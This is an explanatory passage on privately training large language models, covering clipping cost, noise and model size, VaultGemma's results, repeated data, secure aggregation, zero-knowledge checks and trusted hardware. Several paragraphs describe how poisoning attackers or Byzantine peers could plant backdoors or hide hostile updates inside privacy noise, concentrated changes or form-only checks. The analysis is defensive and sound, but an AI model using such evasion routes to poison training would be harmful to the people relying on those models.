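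Clipping also needs a separate gradient for every example, and one gradient of Covenant-72B takes 291 gigabytes at 32 bits. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, found a way to compute each gradient's length without building the gradient. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FlashDP*, combined the steps into one pass and clipped each layer separately. On four A100s, they ran private training steps on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model at 90% of normal speed. They measured only speed, so the result is no evidence of how good a private model of that size would be, but it suggests that clipping itself slows training only slightly.

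### Does longer noise mean a worse model?

Many researchers expected private training to fail on large models because of the √d in the formula. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes of BERT-type models. They chose the training settings on the smallest model of each type and reused them for the larger ones, which if anything favoured the small models. The larger models still did better on all seven tasks.

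In their dialogue experiment, the extra noise made little difference. At ε = 8, private training raised the perplexity of the basic GPT-2 from 18.52 to 23.57, or 27%. It raised that of the medium version, which has nearly three times as many parameters, from 15.40 to 19.25, or 25%, even though the noise vector was about 1.7 times longer.

Shortening the noise by adjusting fewer parameters didn't help much either. An adapter for GPT-2 adjusts about 0.15 million parameters instead of 125 million, so by the formula its noise is 29 times shorter. But Li and colleagues found that full fine-tuning did about as well as adapters. Another method, which adjusts about 10 million parameters, did much worse than full fine-tuning at ε = 8, although the two were almost equal without privacy protection.

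A plausible reason is that the noise spreads evenly over all directions, while fine-tuning probably needs to move the model along relatively few of them. The noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of σC/B, regardless of model size. A larger model has a longer noise vector, but the extra length lies mostly in directions that hardly affect the task.

These models were pretrained on public text without any privacy protection. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning examples, so a model can still reproduce text it memorised during pretraining. Li and colleagues acknowledge that public web text can contain personal information.

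### Training privately from the first step

Pretraining under differential privacy would protect the web text too, but model size makes this difficult. McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at many noise levels and fitted curves that predict the loss. They found that the best model for a given amount of computation is usually at least ten times smaller with privacy than without. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training.

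The computation goes into larger batches instead, because they dilute the noise. For ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is usually 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under the Chinchilla rule. Extra computation eventually stops helping. With text from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss barely improved beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at which point the best model had 114 million parameters. Improving further takes more people's text or a looser privacy budget. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a 1-billion-parameter model optimally could take text from one billion people, a loose budget of ε ≈ 10 and 10²³ operations.

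VaultGemma came close to those figures. It trained for 100,000 steps on sequences of 1,024 tokens, processing about 53 trillion tokens in total, or roughly four passes over a 13-trillion-token collection. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Covenant-72B took only about 1.5 times as many operations, although it has 73 times as many parameters.

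The table shows scores in per cent on three standard tests. Gemma 3 1B is the ordinary counterpart of VaultGemma, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google described VaultGemma at its release as the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy, though larger ones may have followed. In the blog post *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put private training roughly five years behind ordinary training, which looks about right except on the HellaSwag benchmark, where GPT-2 was clearly ahead of VaultGemma.

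VaultGemma's privacy protection seems to stop it reciting its training text. Sinha and colleagues prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages, and it never produced the next 50, even when they allowed a tenth of the text to differ. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested recited a detectable amount. But a random sample like this one contains few of the heavily repeated passages that models recite most readily.

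Privately trained models also make more factual mistakes. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles about AI that were newer than its training data. They then had it write articles on the same subjects and measured the share of correct claims. The share was 32.9% before fine-tuning, 37.7% after fine-tuning without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these subjects. A private model learned a fact only if it recurred several times, and when the model lacked a fact it tended to make one up.

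This would not show up in the loss. On a second set of articles, about science, the private models often had lower perplexity than the non-private one but still got more facts wrong. A validator that scores updates by loss, as Gauntlet did, could therefore miss much of the harm that privacy protection does to a model. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned only one size of model, so we can't tell from their results whether the problem grows with size.

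### What counts as one record?

The developer chooses the unit that the privacy guarantee protects. For VaultGemma, it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a 10,000-token document counts as about ten units. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many.

The definition shows how quickly repetition weakens the promise. Removing one copy of a passage changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Removing *k* copies one after another can change it by

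e^ε × e^ε × … = e^(kε)

With ε = 2, the worst-case factor is 7.4 for one copy of a sequence, 55 for two and 1.2 million for seven. Some documents entered VaultGemma's training mixture up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues state that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. A factor of 1.2 million guarantees almost no protection. The real leakage may be far lower, but the guarantee is weakest for the repeated text that models memorise most, so duplicates still need to be removed before training.

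The same is true of poisoning. Clipping limits the effect of one harmful document, but at the same privacy budget, the bound for an attacker with 250 of them is e^500, which gives no protection.

Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting each person's whole contribution when it's clear who wrote what. A patient with 20 notes in a clinic's files then gets the same guarantee as a patient with one. Larger units need more noise relative to the signal, because there are fewer of them to average over. At the extreme, a project might protect each of 20 hospitals as one unit. With VaultGemma's noise multiplier and a batch of 20, the noise on a model the size of Covenant-72B would be more than 8,000 times as long as *C*.

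### Who adds the noise in a network?

A company training privately in its own data centre adds the noise itself. In a network of strangers, a coordinator could add it, but would see the raw updates first. The peers could instead each add noise with a standard deviation of σC/√R, where *R* is the number of peers, so that the noise in the sum has the full standard deviation of σC. With 20 peers, each update has only 22% of the full noise, so the network also has to hide the individual updates. A peer that skips its share weakens everyone's protection. If half the peers do so, the sum has only 71% of the intended noise.

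VaultGemma's low noise multiplier also depends on random sampling. Each step used roughly one in 24,500 of the available sequences, and an outsider can't tell which. A network that openly assigns text to peers, so that validators can check they used it, reveals which sequences each step uses and would need more noise for the same privacy guarantee.

The noise also helps attackers. Under the distance-based rules, a Byzantine peer can hide its deviation within the disagreement between honest updates. McKenna and colleagues note that privacy noise usually outweighs the natural variation between batches. If the noise is three times as large as that variation, the disagreement grows by a factor of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2, and so does the deviation an attacker can hide.

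### Hiding updates inside a sum

Secure aggregation lets a network learn the sum of the updates without seeing any of them. Every pair of peers agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose that peers A, B and C want to contribute 2, 4 and 3. A and B agree on 17, A and C on 5, and B and C on 8. Then

- A sends 2 + 17 + 5 = 24;
- B sends 4 − 17 + 8 = −5;
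- C sends 3 − 5 − 8 = −10.

The total is 9, the same as 2 + 4 + 3, but the separate messages reveal nothing useful. Real systems do this for every parameter and can rebuild the masks of a peer that drops out.

The protection from cryptographic aggregation depends on how many independent peers contribute to each sum. An attacker who runs 19 of 20 peers can subtract its own updates from the sum and read the remaining peer's update. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) lists poor scaling and this kind of attack with fake participants as weaknesses of the method. Under data parallelism, larger models leave fewer peers in each sum.

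Larger models also make masking harder because their updates need compression. Covenant's peers each kept a different 1.6% of the numbers in their pseudo-gradients. Masks cancel only if everyone sends the same positions, so these peers would have to upload everything. They could agree on a common set of positions beforehand, but then each peer couldn't choose to send its own largest changes.

More fundamentally, Gauntlet, Krum and the median all need the individual updates that secure aggregation hides. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't stop a peer from submitting a malformed or hostile update. But a validator that sees individual updates could try to reconstruct training text from them.

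A network could compromise by hiding individual updates within small groups and testing each group's sum. With groups of five, the validator can trace a bad update only to five peers, and an honest peer's update is hidden among only four others. Smaller groups make bad updates easier to trace but reduce privacy by the same amount.

The conflict matters mainly to groups with private records, because a run on public web pages can leave its updates open.

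### Proving something about a hidden update

A peer can hide its update and attach a proof that the update obeys a rule, usually a limit on its length. Differential privacy also needs this limit. *ByzSFL* (2025) explains that encryption makes such limits hard to apply in the ordinary way, and proposes zero-knowledge proofs instead.

*RoFL* (2021) measured 19 to 20 seconds of server time per client to check the proofs and combine hidden updates of 262,000 parameters. If that time grew in proportion to update size, a full Covenant-72B update would take about two months per peer, in a run that allowed 20 minutes per round. Checking only the 1.6% of numbers that survive compression would still take about a day per peer.

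*RoFL* also offers a shortcut of checking only a random selection of parameters. It assumes that an attack can succeed only if at least 0.5% of the parameters exceed the limit, and accepts a one-in-100-million chance of missing such an attack. This requires about 3,700 checks for a model of any size. But 0.5% of Covenant-72B is over 360 million parameters, and an attacker who pushed only a million past the limit would escape those checks about 95% of the time. The shortcut scales well only if attackers spread their changes across many parameters, and larger models give them more reason to concentrate those changes.

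Other designs avoid heavy proofs by dividing the trust. In *PRECAD* (2021), a client splits its update into two random-looking pieces that add up to the original and sends each to a different server. The servers jointly check that the client clipped its update, and neither learns anything else about it. If the servers pooled their pieces, they could read every update, so participants must trust the two operators not to collude. *Armadillo* (2025) needs only one server and combines secure aggregation with checks on what clients submit. It aims to cut the number of communication rounds, which in the closest earlier system grew with the number of clients. The paper also warns that some protocols have no proof that they stay private once such checks are added.

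These checks all examine only the form of an update, so a backdoor planted through small changes would pass them. Proving that the training step itself was done correctly would give more assurance, but is far slower.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory to hide it even from the machine's owner, and can sign a statement of which program it is running. A check running inside it can read an individual update and release only the verdict.

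Google now trains its Android keyboard models this way. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the steps:

1. A phone confirms that the program allowed to process its data appears in a public log.
2. It encrypts its training data, ties the data to that program and uploads it.
3. A key service, itself running in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to the approved program.
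4. The program trains the model, adds the noise and releases only the protected result.

Outsiders can read the program and confirm that it clips and adds noise as promised. In Google's earlier system, secure aggregation hid the gradients that phones computed, but outsiders could not verify what happened on the servers.

The new system also needed less noise. It holds all the uploads before training starts, so it can space out each phone's contributions evenly. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, a phone took part at most 3 times instead of 8, which cut the noise multiplier from 9.54 to 5.16 for the same privacy. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model trained in three weeks did as well on typing speed and corrections as the previous one. The previous model had taken two months to train and used about three times the privacy budget.

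The largest model that Daly and colleagues trained this way had 10 million parameters, about 7,000 times fewer than Covenant-72B. They expect much larger models to need protected GPUs and faster links between the machines. The method does remove some of the difficulty with size, because phones no longer have to hold the model or compute on it.

However, Google's servers do all the training, so the method keeps data private from the operator but doesn't spread the computation among independent peers. A network of strangers would need protected hardware on the peers' own machines. Daly and colleagues mention OpenFL, an Intel system that uses such hardware to let the server confirm which code each participant ran. That could replace much of the checking, because a peer that provably ran the right program could not have altered its update. The peer could still feed the program poisoned text,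 and nobody could read the text to check it because it is encrypted.

The guarantee also depends on the security of the chip. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current protected hardware has known weaknesses, including side channels, which let an observer learn secrets from things like timing or memory use. Google's system runs on machines owned by one company with a reputation to protect, but in an open network the hardware must protect data from the machine's own owner.
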